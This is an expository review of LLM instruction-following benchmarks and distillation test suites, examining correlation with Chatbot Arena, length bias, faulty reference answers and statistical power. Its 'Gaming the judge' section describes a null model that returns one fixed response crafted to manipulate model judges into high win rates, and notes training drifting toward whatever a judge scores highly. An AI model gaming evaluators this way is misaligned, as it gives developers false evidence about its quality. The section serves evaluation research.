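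The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. Before it, a tuned Mistral model from the company Snorkel scored 34.9% and Claude 3 Opus scored 29.0%, with responses averaging 2,616 and 1,388 characters respectively. Afterwards, Claude 3 Opus led by 40.4% to 30.0%. Open models tuned on preferences lost the most. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues thought this was consistent with some open models having benefited from the judge's bias toward longer responses.

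### The correlation with Chatbot Arena

The main argument for the correction was that it brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter their own requests, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The documentation gives a rise in Spearman correlation from 0.93 to 0.98, while the paper gives the earlier figure as 0.94, calculated over 38 models. With so few models, the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

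A correlation of 0.98 is impressive for a test that costs less than \$10 to run, but it covers models from the very weak to the very strong. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, looked only at 20 top models and found correlations of 0.91 for the length-controlled score and 0.94 for its own new benchmark, Arena-Hard.

The correlation has since fallen further. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compares benchmarks on 23 models, using an Arena ranking that adjusts for style. AlpacaEval's correlation with that ranking was 0.76 for the ordinary win rate and 0.75 for the length-controlled one. All the benchmarks tested did worse than when they were released, but AlpacaEval was among those that declined most. Length control made no useful difference on these models, so its advantage in 2024 may have depended on the models then on the leaderboard.

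Several things could explain the decline. Recent models are closer in ability, developers may have tuned them for this kind of test, and the instructions may have become too easy. The instructions are a plausible part of the problem because the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.93 when the researchers combined the length-controlled score with IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check. Scores on explicit constraints apparently add information about users' preferences that AlpacaEval misses.

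### Gaming the judge

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues had considered that someone might exploit the length correction. If a developer cuts a model's bad answers down to a few characters, the regression may attribute the losses to short answers and predict that the model would do well at equal length. A set of GPT-4 outputs altered this way won only 3.7% of the time but got a length-controlled score of 25.9%. The researchers added a penalty that discourages the regression from attributing too much to length, which lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the actual win rate.

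A later attack was much more effective. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives every instruction the same irrelevant response, designed only to manipulate the judge. The null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, far higher than any real model in the tables above.

This is purely a fault of the judge. The null model never uses the instruction, so harder or more varied instructions wouldn't stop it. The same approach earned top scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which use different questions but also rely on model judges. The researchers called their experiments mainly a proof of concept, and anyone who reads the outputs would notice the cheating at once. The more realistic worry is a weaker version of this, in which training gradually teaches a model to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

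### Separating the judge from the instructions

Critics of AlpacaEval often list its weaknesses together, but they need different fixes. A preference for length, lists or the judge's own style comes from the judge, so a better judge could remove it without any change to the instructions. Instructions that are too simple or don't resemble what people now ask would have to be changed, even if the judge were perfect.

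Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues had three models judge five systems on the same 805 instructions. Mistral Large won 32.7% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was and 45.5% when Mistral Large itself was. Scores differed by up to 17 points between judges, but all three judges ranked the five systems in the same order. An AlpacaEval score therefore depends heavily on the judge, while the ranking is more stable, at least for five systems of clearly different quality.

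The maintainers acknowledged that the instructions might not represent advanced uses of models like GPT-4. They thought this probably made the best closed models look more similar to open ones than they really were.

They also tested how well each of the five sources separates models, and this is the most direct evidence about the Self-Instruct portion. They took 80 instructions from every source, so that size would not matter, and ran a paired t-test for each pair of models. If $\bar{d}$ is the average difference between two models' results on $n$ instructions and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of that difference, the test computes

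$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}},$$

and a value above about 2 counts as a real difference. The Self-Instruct instructions had the least statistical power of the five sources. The PyPI page concludes that "one could remove this dataset from the evaluation set".

Low power could mean that the models perform more similarly on these instructions, or that their results vary more from one instruction to the next. The maintainers left the reason for future work. One likely cause is that most of the requests were already easy for the better models. Even in the original evaluation, text-davinci-003 gave acceptable answers to 88% of them. When both answers are acceptable, chance plays a large part in which one is preferred.

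The finding comes from the first version of AlpacaEval, with one judge and a small group of models, and nobody has updated it. The maintainers also pointed out that a set with high power isn't necessarily better, since unnatural instructions could separate models in the wrong order. Low power per instruction matters less when there are many instructions. If two models differ by ten points and $s_d$ is 0.7, $t$ is about 1.3 with 80 instructions and about 2.3 with all 252, and only the second is enough to establish a difference. The Self-Instruct portion, which AlpacaEval 2 kept in full, can therefore still separate models, but it needs more instructions than the other sources do.

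Some researchers use the 252 instructions twice. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) uses AlpacaEval and the Self-Instruct test set as separate datasets, although the 252 make up all of the Self-Instruct test set and nearly a third of AlpacaEval. Because of this overlap, agreement between results on the two datasets is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Reward-model benchmarks

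AlpacaEval's instructions have also been used to test reward models, which score responses numerically and so provide the signal for much preference training. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. Of the 358 items in the benchmark's Chat section, 290 come from AlpacaEval. If these are a typical sample of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, about 90 of them come from the Self-Instruct test set.

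The Chat section was easy from the start. Of the top 20 open models, 13 got at least 95% of it right. The best model overall scored 96.9% on Chat but 76.8% on Chat Hard, which uses none of the AlpacaEval items. Some of this ease came from the responses being compared, not just the instructions. In 100 of the 290 items, the reward model only had to prefer GPT-4 Turbo's response to Alpaca 7B's. The same instructions could be much harder with two closely matched responses.

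Scores on the whole benchmark also became less useful as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models when used in training. RewardBench also covers safety and reasoning, so this result is only weak evidence about the AlpacaEval items in particular.

The successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), dropped the borrowed prompts and took about 70% of its prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. It then checked the whole set against 20 widely used evaluations to make sure that nothing overlapped. It avoided overlap because developers use a reward-model benchmark to predict how a trained language model will do on tests such as AlpacaEval. If both contain the same prompts, a high correlation between their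 scores may come from the overlap, so it would not show that the benchmark predicts performance on new prompts.

Models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark. The top model scored 98.4% on recognising on-topic answers to general requests, but only 66.3% on recognising whether a response met a precise constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u". The responses as well as the prompts affect how hard each section is, but the gap suggests that a judge can be excellent on general requests like those in AlpacaEval and much less reliable on constraints.

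### AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026

The official AlpacaEval leaderboard seems to be no longer updated. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, an entry in the company Klu's online glossary, it was last updated on 27 December 2024 and includes none of the leading models of 2026. Researchers still run the test themselves, mostly to compare training methods. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it alongside Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports ordinary, yes-or-no and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

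The length correction is also used for other tasks. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies the same kind of regression to comparisons between translations, with about 400 items per comparison.

Many groups keep the 805 instructions but change the judge. *PIKA* (2025), a study of synthetic training data, includes extra results with GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. The Allen Institute for AI switched to GPT-4.1 for its Olmo 3 family of open models because it considered GPT-4.1 more reliable and because the change cut the cost by about 90%. Its report, *Olmo 3* (2025), also questions whether AlpacaEval is useful at all. The report defends the benchmark as a trade-off, arguing that most people like answers with some flair and that few other tests measure how well a model chats. But it admits, "We're incentivized to maximize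 the benchmark—even if we don't like it", and counts the low diversity of chat evaluations as a drawback.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the judge, with GPT-4o and an older GPT-4 as opponents. They are unusually clear that, because of these changes, readers should not compare their scores with the leaderboard or with other papers. They add that the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena applies to the standard judge and opponent, not to theirs.

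Their 2024 experiments also show that a good AlpacaEval score can be hard to interpret. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences between responses, using GPT-4o to rate the responses and supply reference answers. The model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, higher than the 41.4% of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Tsai and colleagues cite another tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama that scored 44.7% on the public leaderboard, compared with 34.4% for its 70-billion-parameter counterpart. They conclude that such a result isn't in itself evidence of a better training method.

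One explanation is that the small model learned GPT-4o's preferences more than it learned to give better answers, since GPT-4o helped to train it and then graded it. Its average response also grew from 2,237 characters to 3,786, twice the length of the larger model's, and the length correction may not remove all of the benefit of longer responses. The other explanation is that most of the 805 requests are simple, so the larger model's extra knowledge and reasoning rarely matter and a small model with a pleasing style can overtake it. Having people judge the same responses would test the first explanation, and giving the same judge harder instructions would test the second. Tsai and colleagues did neither, so their result can't show how much each contributed.

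## The five test sets of language-model distillation research

Many of the small models in the earlier sections learned only from text that a stronger "teacher" model had written. When researchers can run the teacher themselves, they can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Papers on this kind of distillation often report scores on the same five test sets, including SelfInst, which consists of the 252 Self-Instruct test instructions. In some of these papers, the student scores higher than its teacher.

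*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the suite in June 2023. The paper's method trains the student on its own responses, favouring text to which the teacher assigns high probability. It minimises the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This pushes the student to concentrate on the teacher's most likely answers instead of covering all of them.

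### What MiniLLM measured

Gu and colleagues trained their models on Dolly, the collection of instructions and answers by Databricks employees. They used about 12,500 examples for training and kept 500 for testing. Four sets from elsewhere completed the suite:

| Test set | Items | Source of the reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| DollyEval | 500 | Databricks employees |
| SelfInst | 252 | The Self-Instruct researchers |
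| VicunaEval | 80 | ChatGPT |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | About 9,000, from 119 tasks | Public datasets and contributors |
| Unnatural Instructions | 10,000 | text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model |

Only DollyEval comes from the same collection as the training data, so the other four test whether a student model can handle less familiar kinds of request.

ROUGE-L is the only score available for all five sets. Gu and colleagues justify it by citing the Super-NaturalInstructions paper, where ROUGE-L agreed almost perfectly with human ratings of mostly short answers. But for the two largest sets, the main MiniLLM results include only items with reference answers of at least 11 tokens, which excludes the short-answer items where the evidence for ROUGE-L is strongest. In a separate analysis by length, the distillation methods performed about equally well on items with reference answers of at most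 five tokens, while MiniLLM did better than the others on longer ones.

On DollyEval, SelfInst and VicunaEval, the researchers also asked GPT-4 to score each response and its reference answer from 1 to 10, and reported the ratio of the totals:

$$\text{GPT-4 score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{total for the model's responses}}{\text{total for the reference answers}}.$$

If a model's responses to the 252 instructions receive 900 points and the reference answers receive 2,000, the model scores 45. Poor reference answers lower the reference total, which raises every model's score.

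The grading prompt also affects GPT-4 scores. *DISTILLM* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adopted the suite but used a different prompt, in which GPT-4 grades one answer at a time. Its teacher, like MiniLLM's, was a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 tuned on Dolly. It received a GPT-4 score of 35.0 on SelfInst, compared with 42.9 for MiniLLM's teacher, although the two had almost the same ROUGE-L score. GPT-4 scores from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the prompts match.

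SelfInst is also the only one of the five sets on which Gu and colleagues used human judges. Volunteers saw pairs of responses to 50 of its instructions, without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. They preferred the MiniLLM student, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, to students trained by the other methods, and rated it about level with its 13-billion-parameter teacher. Gu and colleagues used only 50 instructions because they found that more made little difference. A win rate near 50% on 50 comparisons has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the test could have missed a sizeable gap between student and teacher.

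### Machine-written answers as the standard

Most projects that generate instructions with a language model use them for training, but this suite uses *Unnatural Instructions* as a test set. Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) intended it as training data. They took 15 examples from the training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions and divided them into five groups of three. They prompted text-davinci-002 with one group at a time, and the model wrote a fourth example with an instruction, an input and any limits on the form of the answer. The model then wrote the answer in a separate step, always choosing the most likely next token.

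This produced 68,478 examples, from which Gu and colleagues sampled their 10,000. Automatic filters removed incomplete examples, duplicates and copies of the examples in the prompt, but nothing checked the answers. When Honovich and colleagues examined 200 examples by hand, 113 were fully correct. Of the rest, 43 had a wrong answer, 35 had an input that didn't match the instruction, and 9 had an incomprehensible instruction.

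A training set can tolerate many such errors, but in a test, a wrong reference answer penalises a student that gets the answer right. Suppose better training raises a student's ROUGE-L from 30 to 34 on the 56.5% of items that are in order and changes nothing on the rest. Its overall score then rises by only $0.565 \times 4$, or about 2.3 points. If the errors are random, they mostly make real differences look smaller. A more serious problem is that a student can gain points by making the same mistakes as text-davinci-002. (The share of faulty items may be different among the longer answers in the main results, since the 200 examples came from the whole collection.)

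*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong, Tran and Chen, 2026) presents one of the faulty items as an example of good performance. The instruction is to take a paragraph with different names for the same thing and write a question about this, but the paragraph is about three different cities, the capitals of California, Florida and Texas. The reference answer is "What is the capital of the United States of America?", which the paragraph can't answer. The student trained with the paper's new method produced exactly this question and so has a ROUGE-L of 1. Another student asked about the distinction between Sacramento and Tallahassee, both of which are in the paragraph, and scored only 0.33. Luong and colleagues present the exact match as better instruction following, but it is weak evidence of that because the instruction doesn't fit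 its input.

Scores on Unnatural Instructions vary very little between runs because the set has so many items. When Ko and colleagues had each model answer the test sets five times, the standard deviation was usually around 0.1 on this set, compared with 0.2 to 1.0 on SelfInst. The low variation makes small differences between students look convincing, but adding more items doesn't correct wrong answers in the set. Unnatural Instructions is also derived from Super-NaturalInstructions, so good results on both are weaker evidence than good results on two unrelated tests.

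### A good reply with a low score

SelfInst has only one hand-written reference answer for each instruction. Suppose an instruction asks for a gift idea for a friend who has just moved house, and the reference answer is "You could give them a plant for the new living room". A student replies, "A toolbox is useful because new homes always need small repairs". Both answers have 11 words and share only "a" and "new" in the same order, so the reply scores 4/22, or 0.18. The nonsensical answer "You could give them a room for the new living plant" shares nine words in order with the reference and scores 0.82.

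The toolbox reply's overlap with its reference is fairly typical. Average ROUGE-L scores on SelfInst in these papers range from about 8 to 24 out of 100. A student model could gain a point without giving better advice, by using more of the references' common phrases.

Some real items have the same problem. Gu and colleagues include one that asks for synonyms of "Sincerely" to use in emails. Since ROUGE-L counts only words that appear in the same order as in the reference, a response that listed six of the reference's synonyms in reverse order would get credit for just one of them.

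Ko and colleagues point out an item whose reference answer is in the wrong programming language. The task is to read the first 10 lines of a file called f using bash, a language for controlling a computer from the command line, but the reference answer, `f.readlines(10)`, is Python. Their student model gave the correct bash command, `head -n 10 f`. If the scoring program splits text at punctuation and counts the words that match in the same order, this command matches one word of the reference and scores 0.29, while another student model's `f -n 10`, which doesn't work, matches two and scores 0.67.

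### SelfInst scores and their spread

DistiLLM, by Ko and colleagues, mixes some of the teacher's distribution into the student's when comparing the two, which makes training more stable. It also stores and reuses the student's responses, so training is 2.5 to 4.3 times faster than with other recent methods. The researchers reran MiniLLM training for comparison.

The table shows SelfInst results for the GPT-2 models that appear in both the original MiniLLM paper and the DistiLLM paper, and for a pair of newer models from the DistiLLM paper. The 2023 scores come from the MiniLLM paper, which reports averages over five responses per instruction but not their spread. The 2024 scores come from the DistiLLM paper, and the number after each is the standard deviation over five random seeds.

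| Model | Training | ROUGE-L, 2023 | ROUGE-L, 2024 | GPT-4 score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B | Teacher | 14.3 | 14.41 ± 0.34 | 34.98 ± 0.92 |
| GPT-2 120M | No distillation | 10.0 | 10.56 ± 0.54 | 18.75 ± 0.55 |
| GPT-2 120M | MiniLLM | 13.2 | 12.44 ± 0.28 | 20.76 ± 0.07 |
| GPT-2 120M | DistiLLM | – | 13.14 ± 0.69 | 22.45 ± 1.29 |
| GPT-2 340M | No distillation | 13.0 | 13.35 ± 0.36 | 27.48 ± 0.51 |
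| GPT-2 340M | MiniLLM | 15.6 | 14.30 ± 0.49 | 27.96 ± 0.57 |
| GPT-2 340M | DistiLLM | – | 15.24 ± 0.43 | 28.34 ± 0.29 |
| GPT-2 760M | No distillation | 12.4 | 13.40 ± 0.35 | 28.58 ± 0.05 |
| GPT-2 760M | MiniLLM | 15.9 | 15.23 ± 0.22 | 31.20 ± 0.23 |
| GPT-2 760M | DistiLLM | – | 15.85 ± 0.44 | 32.29 ± 0.25 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Teacher | – | 18.99 ± 0.61 | 54.11 ± 1.38 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | No distillation | – | 16.52 ± 0.56 | 41.66 ± 0.28 |
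| OpenLLaMA 3B | MiniLLM | – | 19.94 ± 0.58 | 52.66 ± 1.66 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | DistiLLM | – | 20.39 ± 0.56 | 53.29 ± 0.75 |

The DistiLLM students in the table score about 2 to 4 ROUGE-L points higher than the same models without distillation, a gain far larger than the spread.

The differences between distillation methods are much smaller. The paper covers seven students, including three from OPT, a family of Meta models. DistiLLM's lead over the best competing method ranges from 0.94 points to a deficit of 0.37, and averages about half a point. Each score is an average over five seeds, so it is steadier than a single run. If the two standard deviations are $s_A$ and $s_B$, the smallest difference that chance would rarely produce is roughly

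$$2.3\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{5}}.$$

When both are 0.5, the limit is about 0.7 points. When the limit is calculated from the published spreads, DistiLLM's lead exceeds it for three of the seven students.

Even those three leads are less certain than the calculation implies. The seeds affect only which words a trained model samples when it answers, so the spread across seeds doesn't include variation from retraining the model or from the choice of instructions. If the difference between two students had a standard deviation of 10 points across instructions, an average over 252 instructions would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points.

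The two ROUGE-L columns give some idea of how much retraining can change scores. When Ko and colleagues retrained the MiniLLM students, they scored between 0.7 and 1.3 points lower than in the original paper. The DistiLLM students beat the retrained versions, but their scores of 13.14, 15.24 and 15.85 are no better than the original MiniLLM scores of 13.2, 15.6 and 15.9. The two groups divided the Dolly data differently, so comparing DistiLLM with the original scores isn't a fair test of the methods. Still, DistiLLM's lead over the retrained students is no larger than the difference between the two attempts at MiniLLM, so its faster training is a more secure advantage.

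### Students that outscore their teachers

On SelfInst, Ko and colleagues compared 49 small models, seven of them trained without distillation, with their teachers. Eighteen had a higher ROUGE-L than the teacher, but only one had a higher GPT-4 score. It was an OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored 26.2 against its teacher's 25.6, a difference well within the spread. In the original MiniLLM results, the 760-million-parameter GPT-2 student beat its teacher on both ROUGE-L (15.9 to 14.3) and GPT-4 score (44.6 to 42.9), while the LLaMA student fell slightly short on both.

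Gu and colleagues attribute high student scores to how the teachers learned. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model always predicts the next word of a correct answer, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. MiniLLM students train on their own responses, so they get that practice. This could be part of the explanation, but it can't account for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model that scored 13.1 on ROUGE-L without distillation, while the larger teacher model scored 11.2.

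Another likely cause is how the models generate their answers. Both papers sample at temperature 1, so a model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. A model that spreads its probability over many words will often pick an unusual one, which rarely matches the reference. Luong and colleagues found that reverse KL makes students overconfident. These students had an average confidence of 0.91, which was higher than the teacher's and compares with 0.75 for students trained with the standard forward KL. An overconfident student will tend to write more predictable text, which may raise its ROUGE-L even if it has learned less. Researchers could test this by sampling the teacher at a lower temperature.

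Comparing students by ROUGE-L and by GPT-4 score can also give different results. In the MiniLLM paper, ordinary distillation raised the GPT-4 score of a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model from 38.9 to 48.6, while its ROUGE-L went from 13.9 to 13.8. In the DistiLLM paper, the new method beat ordinary distillation on a 340-million-parameter GPT-2 by 2.4 points on ROUGE-L but only 0.2 points on GPT-4 score. GPT-4 has its own biases, so its scores aren't necessarily right in either case, but a gain on ROUGE-L alone is weak evidence that users would prefer the student's answers.

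### Two papers from 2026

The suite was still in use in 2026, often with the same old models. Luong and colleagues, whose paper appeared in April, distilled the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into its two smallest versions and a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT into a 1.3-billion-parameter one. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Their new loss function tries to keep the benefits of reverse KL without the overconfidence, and they compared it with nine others, using ROUGE-L and five seeds:

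| Student | New method | Best of the nine others | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 120M | 12.34 ± 0.58 | 11.67 ± 0.33 | 14.07 ± 0.37 |
| GPT-2 340M | 12.94 ± 0.62 | 12.75 ± 0.29 | 14.07 ± 0.37 |
| OPT 1.3B | 14.37 ± 0.31 | 13.56 ± 0.68 | 16.42 ± 0.69 |

The new method comes first on SelfInst in all three cases. By the same calculation as before, its lead is just large enough to be clear for OPT, borderline for the smallest GPT-2 and far too small in the third case. No student beats its teacher on SelfInst here. The evidence for the method is stronger across the whole suite, where its average lead over the next best method is 0.4 to 1.4 points.

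*EGAD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used both ROUGE-L and the GPT-4 score. Its method starts with tokens the teacher predicts with high confidence and later gives more weight to those it predicts with low confidence. On SelfInst, a 760-million-parameter GPT-2 student trained this way scored 16.8 on ROUGE-L and 44.7 with GPT-4, compared with 15.7 and 42.6 for MiniLLM and 14.5 and 41.3 for the teacher. A 2.7-billion-parameter OPT student scored 16.9 on ROUGE-L, above MiniLLM's 15.9 but below the teacher's 17.9.

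Zhang and colleagues report no spreads for these leads of about one point. They also varied four of the method's settings, one at a time, and reported the effect on SelfInst. All eight alternatives scored 0.4 to 1.1 points lower than the settings used for the main results. If they chose those settings using these test scores, some or all of the lead over MiniLLM may come from that choice.

Some of the paper's details are also hard to reconcile. It describes its third teacher as a LLaMA 3 model with 13 billion parameters, a size Meta never released. It gives a sampling temperature of 0 and calls this consistent with earlier work, although the MiniLLM and DistiLLM papers both used 1. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely next token, so if the paper did use 0, random sampling can't explain why the GPT-2 student beat its teacher.

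### Why researchers keep the suite

Researchers can still have good reasons to use the suite despite all these faults, because the students are very weak by current standards. If GPT-4 gives the reference answers an average of 8 out of 10, a student with a GPT-4 score of 22 averages less than 2. Such a model often fails in obvious ways that word overlap can detect. When Gu and colleagues removed the response-length correction from their method, the smallest GPT-2 student's ROUGE-L on DollyEval fell from 24.6 to 14.7. They found that without such safeguards, models quickly learn to write repeated, short or meaningless strings.

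The students within a paper are also tested on the same instructions and scored against the same reference answers. If one student's good reply scores too low because it differs from the reference, a similar reply from another student usually will too, so much of the error cancels out when the students are compared. Less of it cancels out when a training method changes how long, varied or predictable the responses are, because ROUGE-L is sensitive to all three. Reverse KL and its variants change at least some of these, so the comparison can favour one method even when the tests are identical.

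ROUGE-L is also free, and its scores don't depend on a judge model that a company may change or withdraw. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 teacher got similar scores on SelfInst in the four papers, from 2023 to 2026 (14.3, 14.4, 14.1 and 14.5), even though each group tuned its own copy.

The students' scores are much less consistent. Ko and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 student with a modified reverse KL loss from the DistiLLM paper, without using the student's own responses, and it scored 12.98. Luong and colleagues got 10.69 with the same loss and student. They had removed extra training steps, such as fine-tuning the student before distillation, to isolate the effect of the loss. The 2.3-point difference is about twice the largest ROUGE-L lead that DistiLLM or either of the 2026 methods had over its closest competitor on SelfInst. Comparing scores across papers would put the 2024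 loss above the 2026 one, which scored 12.34, even though the newer loss scored 1.65 points higher when the same group trained students with both.

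## The WizardLM test set and the charge that the instructions are too easy

AlpacaEval's maintainers found that the 252 instructions separated models less well than its other sources did, but didn't establish why. One possible reason is that most of the instructions are easy. Researchers from Microsoft and Peking University made this charge in *WizardLM* (2023), which introduced a LLaMA model of that name, and they offered 218 test items of their own with a wider range of difficulty. Their most striking evidence is that WizardLM lost to ChatGPT overall but beat it on the hardest items.

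### How Evol-Instruct makes instructions harder

WizardLM's training data came from a method called Evol-Instruct, which Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) set out in the conference version of the paper. It starts with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, and ChatGPT rewrites them over four rounds. In each round, a program picks one of six prompts at random for each instruction. Five of these ask for a more difficult version:

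- **Add constraints:** add one more condition.
- **Deepening:** ask about the subject in more depth.
- **Concretizing:** replace general ideas with more specific ones.
- **Increase reasoning:** make the answer require more steps.
- **Complicate input:** add material such as a table, a formula or code.

The prompts limit ChatGPT to making the instruction "a bit harder" and adding no more than 10 to 20 words, because Xu and colleagues thought filling the data with extremely complex instructions would harm the trained model. The sixth prompt, for broadening, has ChatGPT write a new instruction in the same field, of similar length and difficulty but on a rarer subject.

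Suppose the starting instruction is "Write a short poem about the sea". Three rewrites might go like this:

1. Adding a constraint gives "Write a short poem about the sea in which the first letters of the lines spell SALT".
2. Concretizing replaces "the sea" with "the North Sea in a January storm, as a lighthouse keeper sees it".
3. Complicating the input adds a table of tide times and the sentence "The poem must mention the time of the highest tide in this table".

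Almost any short poem about the sea would satisfy the first version, but the last one requires four lines that begin with the right letters, a particular scene and point of view, and a fact from the table.

Evol-Instruct has no word-overlap filter like the one in Self-Instruct, which tends to reject instructions that add only a little to an existing one.

Rewriting can also make an instruction worse. In one published example, the rewritten question is how many times faster light is than sound in a vacuum, where sound can't travel.

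ChatGPT also answers each new instruction, and the method discards a rewrite in four cases:

- ChatGPT judges that the rewrite adds no information to the original.
- The answer contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words such as "the".
- The rewrite copies a phrase from the prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

The old instruction then goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round. These rules don't test whether an answer is right. The second rule removes many instructions that ChatGPT can't handle, so the data probably doesn't get much harder than ChatGPT can manage.

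The process took 624,000 requests to ChatGPT and produced 250,000 instructions. Xu and colleagues trained WizardLM on a random sample of 70,000, to match the number of user conversations in Vicuna's training data.

### The 218 items and their difficulty scores

The 2023 version of *WizardLM* describes the test items, which Evol-Instruct did not produce, as real requests from online projects, platforms and forums. In the 2024 version, the researchers say they created the set manually, and they call it WizardEval. It covers 29 skills, including coding, mathematics, reasoning and writing, with only seven or eight items per skill on average. The 2023 abstract reports that WizardLM reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's performance on 17 of the 29, but one or two unusual items could easily change the result for any skill.

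Xu and colleagues built the WizardLM test set because they thought earlier tests contained too few difficult instructions. In their difficulty figure, its 218 items are spread fairly evenly from easy to hard, while the Self-Instruct and Vicuna test sets are bunched at the easy end.

The difficulty scores come from a language model. The researchers describe asking ChatGPT to rate the "difficulty and complexity" of their training instructions from 1 to 10, and they presumably used the same prompt for the test items. A single number can't show whether an item needs specialist knowledge, long reasoning or attention to many conditions. Confused questions may also get higher scores because they can look difficult.

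Using ChatGPT to rate difficulty is also a problem because it is one of the models being tested. If it gives higher difficulty ratings to instructions it tends to answer badly, any rival will look better on those it rates hardest. This matters less if the rival has the same weaknesses, as WizardLM may well have, because it was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

### Losing overall and winning on hard items

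For the human comparison, ten annotators judged responses from WizardLM, ChatGPT and other models without knowing which model wrote which. Against ChatGPT, the results were as follows:

| Items | WizardLM preferred | ChatGPT preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 218 | 28.0% | 40.8% | 31.2% |
| Difficulty 8 or more | 42.9% | 35.0% | 22.1% |

The overall figures match 61 wins, 89 losses and 68 ties for WizardLM. ChatGPT leads by 12.8 points on the whole set, but WizardLM leads by 7.9 points on the hardest items.

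If these differences are real, the result of a test depends on its mix of easy and hard items. Suppose 55 of the 218 items, about a quarter, have a difficulty of 8 or more. ChatGPT must then lead by about 20 points on the other 163. For a test in which a share $h$ of the items is hard,

$$\text{WizardLM's lead} \approx 8h - 20(1-h).$$

ChatGPT leads by about 19 points when 5% of the items are hard, but WizardLM leads by about 2 when 80% are hard. An easy test can therefore rank two models in the wrong order for someone whose requests are mostly hard, even with a perfect judge and thousands of items.

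An easy test can also hide a difference between models. If two models score the same on easy items but one leads by 30 points on hard ones, a test with 5% hard items would show a lead of 1.5 points. A test of 252 instructions can't reliably detect a lead that small.

The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence that WizardLM really beats ChatGPT on hard items is weak. If $w$ and $l$ are the shares of wins and losses on $n$ items, the 95% margin of error on the lead is

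$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w-l)^2}{n}}.$$

Even if all 218 items had been hard, the margin of error would be about 12 points, larger than WizardLM's 7.9-point lead. Establishing a lead of that size would take around 480 hard items. Having ten annotators helps average out personal taste, but it can't make up for a small number of items.

ChatGPT's overall lead is only slightly larger than its margin of error of 11 points. The contrast between hard items and the rest has slightly better support than WizardLM's win. With 55 hard items, the contrast is about 28 points and its margin of error is about 26. This assumes the researchers chose the cut-off of 8 before seeing the results, since a different cut-off could have given a smaller contrast.

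GPT-4's scores, which the researchers also collected, conflicted with their annotators' judgments, placing ChatGPT above WizardLM on the hard items. *WizardLM* attributes the conflict to the annotators' preference for tidy formatting and to the extra credit they gave for working code and mathematics. The formatting preference would be a reason to trust the human result less, while the credit for working answers would be a reason to trust it more. It would be surprising if a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers outperformed ChatGPT on the hardest tasks, so it seems at least as likely that the annotators preferred WizardLM's presentation.

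The team that trained WizardLM also chose the test items, the skills and the difficulty scale. Because it trained the model on instructions with added constraints and complicated inputs, it would naturally think of difficulty in similar terms when putting together a test, even without any intention to favour the model. The 2024 version of the paper no longer mentions a win over ChatGPT on hard items in its abstract or list of main findings.

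### FLASK's five levels of knowledge

*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) rated the difficulty of items from both test sets on the same scale. The benchmark has about 1,700 items from some 120 sources, including all 252 Self-Instruct instructions and 216 of the 218 WizardLM items. GPT-4 labelled each item with a difficulty level from 1 to 5 and with the three most relevant of 12 skills, such as factuality and logical correctness.

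The levels measure how much knowledge an item requires. Anyone could answer a level 1 item without formal education, such as the question of what a second-year college student is called. Level 3 needs formal education, level 4 needs a degree in the subject, and level 5 needs professional expertise, for example to prove a theorem about Fourier series. Ten people checked the labels on a sample of 200 items, and their difficulty ratings correlated at 0.77 with GPT-4's. The ten raters agreed only moderately with each other, so GPT-4's labels are probably about as good as such labels can be.

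Ye and colleagues put 89 expert-level items into a separate hard set and listed where they came from:

| Source | Items in FLASK | Items in the hard set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA (university-level theorems) | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| MMLU | 57 | 8 | 14% |
| Self-Instruct test set | 252 | 8 | 3% |
| Koala | 176 | 5 | 3% |
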